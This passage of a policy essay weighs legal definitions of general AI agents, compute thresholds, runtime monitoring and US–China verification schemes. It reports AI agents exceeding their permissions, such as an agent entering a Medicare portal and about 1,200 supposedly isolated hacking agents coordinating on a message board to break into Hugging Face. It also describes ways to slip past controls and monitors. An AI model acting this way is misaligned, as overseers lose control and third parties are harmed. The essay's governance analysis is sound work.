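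Permissions are less informative for coding agents, because a system that can run any code can do most things a computer can do. A draft European cybersecurity standard lists this ability as a risk, according to Nannini and colleagues. Developers usually run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can't affect anything outside. But a permission list records only what an agent is allowed to reach. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had no permission to do so. An agent could also use email, which many services need, to persuade a person to do something the agent can't do itself.

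Lawmakers could also draw the line by running time, since services work in what the reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* calls "bounded time" and general agents do not. An operator could show compliance by naming the date or delivery at which the system stops. This rule would cover an agent with a standing goal, but a builder could evade it by ending the agent every hour and starting a new one that reads the old one's notes. The law would have to count both as one system whenever memory or unfinished plans pass between them.

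A strict time limit would also prohibit some harmless systems. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month, with instructions to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These agents had a continuing goal, but the harm they did was too small to need a treaty. The limit would also prohibit the services in Drexler's defence, because they would have to watch for rogue agents continuously.

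### Capability, purpose and design

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes drawing the line at systems that combine three properties, which he thinks pose the most acute risks. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means performing at expert level, which a general system must do across a broad range of tasks. For example, a trading bot is autonomous, the language model GPT-4 is general, and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold is intelligent.

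The rules become stricter the more of the properties a system has. With one property, a developer can train freely but may need approval to deploy. With two, the developer must register before training and later submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. With all three, a national authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts, and the finished system needs a kill switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre would also prohibit any model that exceeds a fixed limit on computing power until an international agreement lifted the limit.

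The combination of all three properties describes a general agent more closely than any single property does, and it shows developers what they could give up to avoid the strictest rules. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for any harm without the victim having to prove fault. The burden of proof would be on developers, who could return to ordinary liability by convincing an agency, or an auditor it has accredited, that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is safe and controllable. Liability alone would do little about a disaster that left nobody able to pay or sue, and Aguirre accepts that preventing large-scale harm requires regulation.

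Technical progress has already made this line harder to apply. Aguirre counted GPT-4 as neither autonomous nor expert-level. A leading model of 2026 is general, and a few lines of scaffolding can let it work through long tasks on its own. Whether it matches experts across a broad range of tasks depends on which tasks the regulator picks. If the regulator concludes that it does, a supervised coding agent built on that model belongs in the same tier as a money-maximiser, because supervision is easy to remove. Aguirre acknowledges part of this problem, noting that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

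A law based on purpose would come closer to targeting what makes an agent dangerous, since the same model can serve as a translator or a money-maximiser, depending mainly on what its owner asks for. The law could prohibit giving a model an open-ended goal, and a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had done so. This would leave nearly all useful services legal, but it would miss anyone who lied about their purpose or kept no record of it. Accidents would be even harder to cover, since a misaligned system may pursue a goal its owner never chose. Purpose would therefore be more useful for deciding how severely to punish a builder than for finding the agent.

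A law could instead describe a safe design and treat everything else with suspicion. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what is known about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would estimate their uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act. Bengio suggested using it for research and as a guardrail that checks whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

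This line would prohibit every system that acts, including self-driving cars and coding agents, so few countries would accept it as the entire law. It would work better as an exemption for systems that only answer questions. Even then, somebody could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which step is most likely to make money and have a simple program carry out each answer. The exemption would therefore need Aguirre's condition for passive systems, that they be very limited in their ability to act "even under modest modification".

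The developer would also have to prove that the system has no goals, which no single line of code can show. Drexler observes that optimising advice for its results favours manipulating the people who receive it, which suggests a test. Testers could ask the same factual question in settings where the answer would change what people do next and in settings where it would not. If the answers shifted in a consistent direction, the system would probably be less passive than its developer believed. Finding no such shift would be weaker evidence that the system is passive, since a capable system might recognise the test.

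### Five systems on either side of the lines

Suppose a regulator has to classify five systems:

- a translator that turns one text into another
- a coding agent that works in a sandbox and waits for a person to approve its changes
- a trading agent that buys and sells shares all day with its owner's money
- a network of services that plan jointly and carry out the plan
- an open-weight model whose users can download scaffolding separately

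In the table, a line "catches" a system if the system is prohibited or needs approval before training.

| Line | Translator | Supervised coding agent | Always-on trading agent | Services that plan jointly | Open-weight model with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with tools | Permits | Catches | Catches | Catches the network but may permit each part | Catches once assembled |
| Autonomy at level 5 | Permits | Permits | Catches | Depends on whether an AI counts as a user | Depends on the settings |
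| Control of money, servers or unrestricted code | Permits | Permits in a sandbox | Catches | Catches if inspectors add up the permissions | Catches once connected |
| No end point | Permits | Permits | Catches | May permit, since each job ends | Depends on the use |
| Aguirre's three properties | Permits, with a safety case if the model is general | Catches if the model is expert-level | Permits if narrow | Catches if judged as a whole | Catches if expert-level |
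| Open-ended purpose | Permits | Permits | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the shared goal | Unknown at release |
| Non-agentic design | Permits | Catches | Catches | Catches if any part acts | Catches unless proven passive |

The translator is legal under every line, so protecting it is no reason to prefer one line over another. The trading agent is harder to classify. It runs continuously and controls money, but if it can only trade shares, it is not a general agent, because it does not work across many domains. A law based only on supervision, permissions or running time would still prohibit it.

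A better statute would probably combine several criteria. It could presume that a system needs permission if it acts in a loop, can spend money or run code of its own choosing, does so without human approval, and has no set stopping point. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that the system can act in only one narrow domain. The coding agent would fall outside the presumption, while the trading agent and the vending machine could rebut it. The operator should have to prove narrowness through the system's technical permissions, since telling a general model to trade does not make it narrow.

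The last two columns contain the most conditions because those systems have no obvious boundaries. A regulator has to decide what counts as one system before applying any test.

### Permitted parts and a prohibited whole

The composition problem is that people could combine services to do anything a single general agent can do, as Drexler acknowledges. One service might forecast prices, another propose plans, a third write code and a fourth make payments. Each has a bounded task and might pass inspection, but together they could pursue an open-ended goal across many domains.

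In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Because these were hacking agents, the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary services would join forces. But it shows that approving each agent separately, on the assumption that it will work alone, is not enough.

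A regulator can't approve every combination of services in advance, because fifty services can form 1,225 pairs and more than a quadrillion larger groups. Regulating the connections between services is more realistic. Operators would have to record which services can call which others, and get permission before adding a link that lets a group plan and act without a person.

A law that treated every connected group of services as a prohibited agent, though, would remove some of the best ways to keep AI under control. Drexler argues that a set of services differs from a single agent because a client can consult one service and then ask its competitor. A service that works as a fixed function also cannot negotiate a secret deal with the others. Aguirre wants people to build powerful tools out of several parts that humans can monitor.

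Aguirre's method for counting computation could help regulators decide where a system ends. It starts with one output and traces back through every computation that could have changed it, including the work of other AI models. The trace stops where a person significantly changed the input. For example, a payment service might act on a plan that was based on a forecast, which was itself based on an AI-written news summary. If nobody intervened, all four services belong to one system. If a manager substantially rewrote the plan, the payment service is separate from the other three.

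The method was not meant for this purpose, and it has two weaknesses. So much online writing now comes from AI that a trace could spread across much of the internet. Companies would also dispute what counts as a "significant" change, and might pay people to make token edits. Regulators could limit the trace to services that exchange instructions or share memory, and require evidence that the person making a change understood the plan and could have rejected it.

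Someone must also be responsible for the combined system. Gardhouse and colleagues call the division of responsibility among developers, providers and users the "many-hands problem". Osmond and Jego give the example of a company that takes another firm's open-weight model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The company has fundamentally changed what the model can do, but they find no clear framework in the AI Act for assigning liability for the result. The natural rule is that whoever connects the parts is responsible for the system they form. If the parts connect themselves, as OpenAI's agents did, whoever was running them should be responsible.

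Lawmakers face a difficult choice over open-weight models. If the law covers only the finished agent, the publishers of the weights and the scaffolding have done nothing wrong, and enforcers must find the person who put them together at home. If it covers what somebody could easily make from the weights, it may prohibit releasing almost any capable model. Aguirre takes the stricter view, allowing no exemption for open weights and assuming that users will remove any safeguards they can. That is safer, but it would burden ordinary users the most.

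### A ban or a licence

Whether the law bans or licenses general agents affects how much harm a vague definition of them does. Under a ban, nobody may build or run a general agent, and a prosecutor has to prove that the accused did. Under a licence, a developer may build one after satisfying a regulator that it is safe.

A broad legal definition of a general agent suits mild duties such as registration, but a prohibition needs a narrow definition or a second, more careful examination. Suppose inspectors test 100,000 AI systems, ten of which are general agents. The test finds nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 1,000 systems, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged systems are general agents. Banning every flagged system would close roughly 1,000 lawful services, and companies would soon demand a narrower definition. The same errors would be tolerable if the flagged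 companies only had to apply for a licence and explain their systems.

Licensing also makes some offences easier to prove. A prosecutor would still have to show that the system needed a licence, but could do so from observable features such as its permissions. There would be no need to prove that the system was becoming a rogue agent. A regulator can also set conditions before the system runs. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where somebody might have stopped an agentic system, they usually lacked the technical means, which a licence could require from the start.

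Reckless builders won't apply for a licence. A regulator may also come to depend on the companies it licenses for expertise, and approve systems it doesn't understand. If the defence can't contain even one rogue agent, a single mistaken licence could be disastrous, so a ban is safer until developers can give much stronger evidence of control. Licensing makes better use of what inspectors know if the defence can withstand most failures. Aguirre's proposal uses both, licensing systems that combine the three properties and banning those above the computing limit.

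Neither exists yet for general agents in the United States. The relevant section of a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. A week after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. The government showed that it could act quickly without defining an agent. But the controls depended on who was using the models rather than what the models were doing, and they interrupted harmless work along with any dangerous use.

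Lawmakers can test a definition before they adopt it. They could give inspectors in several countries the same descriptions of 50 systems and measure how often they agree on which are prohibited. Engineers and lawyers could then try to build a harmless agent that pursues an open-ended goal but is still permitted under the definition. Once the law was in force, the clearest sign of failure would be products designed to meet its wording while evading its purpose, such as agents that avoid a 24-hour limit by shutting down after 23 hours and restarting from their own notes.

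## Checking what training-compute controls can see

Inspectors applying any of these definitions would have to study each system closely. Counting the arithmetic used to train a model is much simpler, and several governments have written thresholds for training compute into their rules. Ansari, in a taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, explains that compute appeals to regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of power. Governments can use export controls to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Anyone with the right records can count operations, while there is no unit for measuring how dangerous an algorithm is.

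Few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a government can regulate much of the supply through a handful of firms. Ansari warns that this opportunity is narrowing. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission says the developer must then notify it within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide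 which models are general-purpose. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure for reports to the federal government. It also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which could reach 10²⁶ in about twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

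Developers can estimate the EU figure in two ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They can work from chip use. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 30 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. They can also work from the model's design, using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so the true figure for that model could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Ansari points out that these regimes rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check.

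Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments to the act that took effect in July left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. In September,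 Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update that state's definition.

Whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise as companies train larger ones. Enforcers trying to prevent rogue agents would want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, so they would need to lower the threshold as better methods get the same capability from less compute. If methods improved threefold a year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. France and Germany have asked for the threshold to be raised.

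### From the operations to the product

The total compute used in a training run doesn't show what the model studied or which behaviour the developer rewarded. A thousand words of a French novel add about as much to the total as a thousand words from the log of an agent trading shares. The total also leaves out many of the choices that separate a service from a general agent, because whoever uses the model chooses its instructions, tools, permissions and stopping point after training ends.

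The Commission's guidelines illustrate part of this problem with several hypothetical models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One was trained on a broad range of text and is probably general-purpose. Others transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather, and they are not general-purpose if that is all they do well. All of them used ten times the 10²³ FLOP threshold, so a regulator has to look at what each model does to classify it. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is an even worse proxy for open-ended goals, since a general-purpose model may be used only to translate letters.

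### Two developers with matching records

Suppose two companies download the same open-weight model, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and each spends another 10²³ FLOP on post-training. The first wants to sell a coding service. It gives the model programming jobs, rewards it when the code passes tests, and trains it to hand over the result and stop. The second wants a system that makes money indefinitely. It puts the model in simulated markets, rewards every increase in its balance, and never rewards it for stopping. Both rent the same number of chips from the same provider for the same number of days.

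Each company has added 0.5% to the original training compute. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, here 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Both companies are far below either threshold. California would add the new compute to the original, but the total of 2.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still well under its threshold of 10²⁶.

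Moving the thresholds wouldn't help. A rule that depends only on compute treats equal amounts equally, so any threshold that covers the second company also covers the first. More detailed records, such as how long the model spent acting and how long the company spent updating its weights, might help a little. But developers can train coding services on jobs that last for hours, and the two companies' records could then look much the same.

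Without doing any training, a hobbyist now downloads the original model, writes a loop that lets it use a browser and a bank account, and tells it to keep making money.

| | Coding service | Trained money-maker | Scaffolded money-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Further training | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | None |
| Over the EU's one-third line | No | No | No |
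| Over California's 10²⁶ line | No | No | No |
| Stops when a job is done | Yes | No | No |

The original developer has duties under EU law because training its model took more than 10²⁵ operations, but it cannot supervise everyone who downloads the weights. Counting the computation used to run the model as well would make little difference. At two operations per parameter per token, an agent that uses 100 billion parameters and processes ten million tokens a day performs 7.3 × 10²⁰ operations in a year. About 13,700 such agents would have to run for a year to reach 10²⁵ operations together.

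### Capability outside the counted run

The hobbyist's agent matters more if people can get a model to do more than its training prepared it to do unaided. According to Ansari, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted in 2024 because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and because thresholds ignore improvements that people make when they use a model. Later work has strengthened the second objection in particular.

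An AI system can make up for some training by computing more during use. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the early example of IBM's Deep Blue, which searched more than 100 million chess positions a second during play. A limit on training would not have covered most of the computation behind its moves. Language models now also compute more during use, by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can compute for longer.

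That hundredfold saving is an illustration, and each further gain from substituting inference compute for training compute takes much more inference compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. If ten times the compute adds ten percentage points, adding twenty points takes a hundred times the compute.

The best evidence on scaffolding comes from *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026), which tests how much a scaffold adds and whether training can build the same ability into the model. Without a scaffold, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, solved about 31% of a test set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The scaffold called the model many times, first for independent attempts and then for new solutions based on groups of earlier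 ones. With 85 calls per problem, accuracy rose to 43.6% without any change to the model's weights.

They then trained a copy of the model on transcripts of successful scaffolded runs, so that it could carry out the whole procedure in one pass. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Fine-tuning with more adjustable parameters added only 2.2 percentage points, but starting from a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

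Gai and colleagues also prove that a scaffold can do things its model cannot. For example, a model might only be able to tell whether one place on a map connects directly to another. A scaffold that lists the places already visited can use the model's answers to work out whether any route leads from the start to the destination. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no model of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for every map with only a short chain of reasoning.

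These experiments used small models, and the scaffold worked on a bounded problem and then stopped, so they don't show how much scaffolding would add to a leading model with an open-ended goal. QED-Nano, a small model that its developers had trained heavily to write proofs, showed no clear gain from scaffolds of up to seven calls, although a much larger scaffold did help. The findings favour compute controls in one way, because a developer who wants to build a scaffold's abilities into the weights may have to train a larger model. But someone who keeps using the scaffold doesn't have to train anything.

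Most of the computation behind a distilled model also goes uncounted, because the copier's chip records contain none of the computation that produced the stronger model. The Commission expects its one-third rule to exempt most fine-tuning as well. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission's AI Office assumed when drafting the rule in 2025 that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the heavier duties for systemic risk. The rule spares many harmless adaptations from paperwork, but it can also exempt adaptations that turn a service into an agent.

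### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this, because a threshold can be useful without identifying agents. Regulators can't study every model, and training compute gives them an easy way to decide which to study first. Developers know roughly how large a run will be before they start it, so regulators can ask questions before the model exists. Ansari criticises the thresholds for ignoring inference but still calls them a useful "pre-screen". If a harmless model crosses the threshold, the main drawback is some extra work for its developer and the regulator.

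A dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a more serious problem. Kimi K2.5, for instance, would escape the EU's presumption, although it performed about as well as Grok 4. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose such risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Its scientific panel, whose members took up their posts in June 2026, can alert it to candidates, but somebody has to notice the model first. Regulators could check the threshold by recording what share of each year's strongest models fall below it. A rising share would mean that the threshold was too high.

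A cap is stricter than a filter because it forbids training runs above a set size. Several draft treaties would impose one. A low enough cap could prevent new general agents by stopping anyone from training a model capable enough to be the core of one. The cap would have to fall as training methods improved, and it would not restrict models people had already downloaded.

A cap on training compute low enough to prevent a rogue agent would also prevent every service that needs an equally capable model, including the services in Drexler's defence. If a rogue agent and the service that could contain it both need a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, no cap can stop the agent and still allow the service. A government might still want a cap to gain time, but it would be relying on prevention and giving up the more capable services that the defence may need.

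### Telling an agent from a service

Several proposed repairs would give inspectors more information than the total compute used in training. One could test these repairs by collecting the records of 100 matched pairs, each with an agent and a service built on the same model, and asking inspectors to identify the agent in each pair. Inspectors who guessed would get about 50 pairs right.

They would probably do little better with workload classification, in which software infers what kind of computing a customer is doing from signals the cloud provider records, such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and they become less accurate when customers spread training across several providers.

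Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only separate AI training from other computing. It would correctly label both companies in the example as training a model, but the inspector would still not know which was building the agent. It would also correctly label the hobbyist as not training anything, but it would give someone using a translator the same label. Electricity records reveal even less. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, but an inspector could not tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

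In customer checks, a cloud provider would verify who its customers are and who owns their companies, and ask what the computing is for, much as a bank does. The stated purpose is relevant to whether a system is an agent or a service, but the customer chooses what to write. Both companies in the example could honestly write "training a business assistant".

Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at data or code. This protects trade secrets but also keeps the provider from learning what the customer is rewarding the model for. Customers who train large models are few and easy to identify, but people who only use models are harder to check because software can send enormous numbers of small requests. Knowing a customer's identity would be more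 useful after an incident, and the prospect of being traced might deter people with something to lose.

Monitoring a model while it runs has the best chance of passing the test, because the provider may be able to read the model's instructions and see which tools it uses. An instruction to keep making money indefinitely would be easy to recognise. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at this stage and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. A second rater checked seven ratings, agreed with five and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, and the paper assesses separately whether it would withstand an adversary.

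However, the provider may see only part of the system. If the scaffolding runs on the customer's own computer, the provider receives separate requests to summarise a web page or write some code, and each looks like a bounded job. Linking the requests over several weeks might expose the standing goal. But the provider would have to keep and study detailed records of what all its customers do, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

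A hobbyist who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't use a provider, and Ansari treats such use as a gap in coverage. People who fine-tune a model can also remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the platform that runs it can survive. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such a state would control both the computers and the logs that inspectors would need to read.

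## Verifying compliance between states that distrust each other

A government can't order a rival state to hand over its records, as it can with companies on its own territory. Rivals that agree to limit AI therefore need checks that would work even if one of them were cheating with all the resources of a state. Two recent proposals describe such checks in unusual detail. Both depend on the United States and China acting together, and begin by tracking AI chips. They aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, so a less capable general agent might break none of their rules.

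In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose freezing the development of general AI, possibly for decades, while today's applications stay in use. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The other proposal is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Under Plan A, AI keeps improving under joint supervision, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

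### Registering chips under the MIRI draft

Suppose the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the MIRI agreement day to day, sends an inspector to China. The agency would answer to an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and at first include only the United States and China.

The inspector starts with the register of chips, which measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip designed by Nvidia. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member must place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register anything. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Members must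 update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction, so nobody can remove chips from the register as broken and then secretly repair them.

Under the draft's training rules, anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Above that, the developer must show the agency its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve the run in writing. The draft bans new models above 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training for models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the 10²⁴ limit to train. The agency can make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

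Inspectors then check what the registered chips are doing, using cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If they can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

This would give inspectors much more information than a total of operations, which can't distinguish agents from services. The two companies that each added 10²³ FLOP of training to the same open-weight model, one for a coding service and the other for a money-maker, would both be exactly at the limit and need approval. Inspectors would read the code and see that the second company rewards every increase in a bank balance. They could refuse to approve it, although the draft's list of permitted techniques covers training methods, not goals.

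### What an unregistered cluster can do

An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, but training runs use only part of that. At 40% use, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% use, so they get 7.3 days and two years.

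On either assumption, the owner of a small cluster could secretly pass the reporting threshold but would need years to reach the level at which new models are banned. The limit on further training is easier to break. Sixteen chips could train an existing model with another 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at the faster rate, or in six months at the slower one.

A cheat could also split the work between buildings. Ten clusters of 16 chips, each in a separate building, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if they could train together without losing speed. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were working together. For now, training across distant sites is much less efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1%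 of the scale of a frontier model.

Better training methods are a bigger threat to the limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five or six chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and a single chip could do it after three. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

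### Banning research

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The research restrictions cover work that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal.

To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Two large states could keep track of 5,000 people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.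 One good idea can matter a great deal. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress.

Critics have attacked Plan A for putting far fewer limits on what researchers may share. In the discussion after its launch, one commenter argued that researchers who communicate freely will probably find a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, which no chip register could then contain. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers share would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Another participant pointed out that sharing such a method only between the US and Chinese governments would not save the agreement, because each could then use it secretly.

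### Finding chips that nobody declared

The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed and their judgements about how hard an undeclared cluster would be to find. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
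| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably hard |
| 16 | 11 kW | 7 days | 2 years | Hard |

Satellites work best on the largest sites, which need substations and transmission lines and give off a lot of heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with what companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. Images can expose a false declaration, but they don't show what a building contains. An aluminium smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Small clusters are harder to spot, since 16 chips draw only about as much power as a home charger for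 an electric car.

For medium-sized clusters, inspectors would compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Those records don't show where smuggled chips end up, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a state gathered 100,000 of them in one place, it could exceed the ban's training limit in an afternoon.

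People are the best source of information on small or well-hidden projects. The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, voids contracts that would silence them, and requires members to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other states, because even a secret project that carefully divides up its work needs many staff. Whistleblowing is less useful against a project with very few staff, such as five loyal engineers.

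Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If sales records, satellites and whistleblowers each had a 60% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would is 94%. But a state that hid smuggled chips in a working smelter would evade both the records and the satellites, leaving only the 60% chance that a whistleblower would expose it.

Any member that suspects a violation can ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. No member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If a country had 1,000 suspicious buildings, 20 random visits would have only a 2% chance of including the right one, so inspectors would depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

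The voting rule is a more serious weakness. The Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so as drafted, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. In a council of two, that rule would let each power inspect the other whenever it had a complaint. The draft relies instead on each power's own intelligence service. A veto would look suspicious, but other governments might hesitate to impose sanctions because of a veto alone.

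Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* lists further measures against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including visa bans, trade restrictions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Such action raises the separate problem of who may enforce the rules by sabotage.

### Supervised progress under Plan A

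Plan A's inspectors would also begin by finding chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says the two countries would take joint control of new chips and trace old ones through customer records. They would then move the chips into "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed.

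Both countries would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together, instead of fixing a limit on training. Companies would keep training and selling better models until the mid-2030s, when development would pause at about the level of the best human experts. The plan then allows roughly ten years to use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. From 2030 companies could not train new open-weight models, but they would have to publish the research behind their closed ones. Owners of phones and laptops would need no licence, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world.

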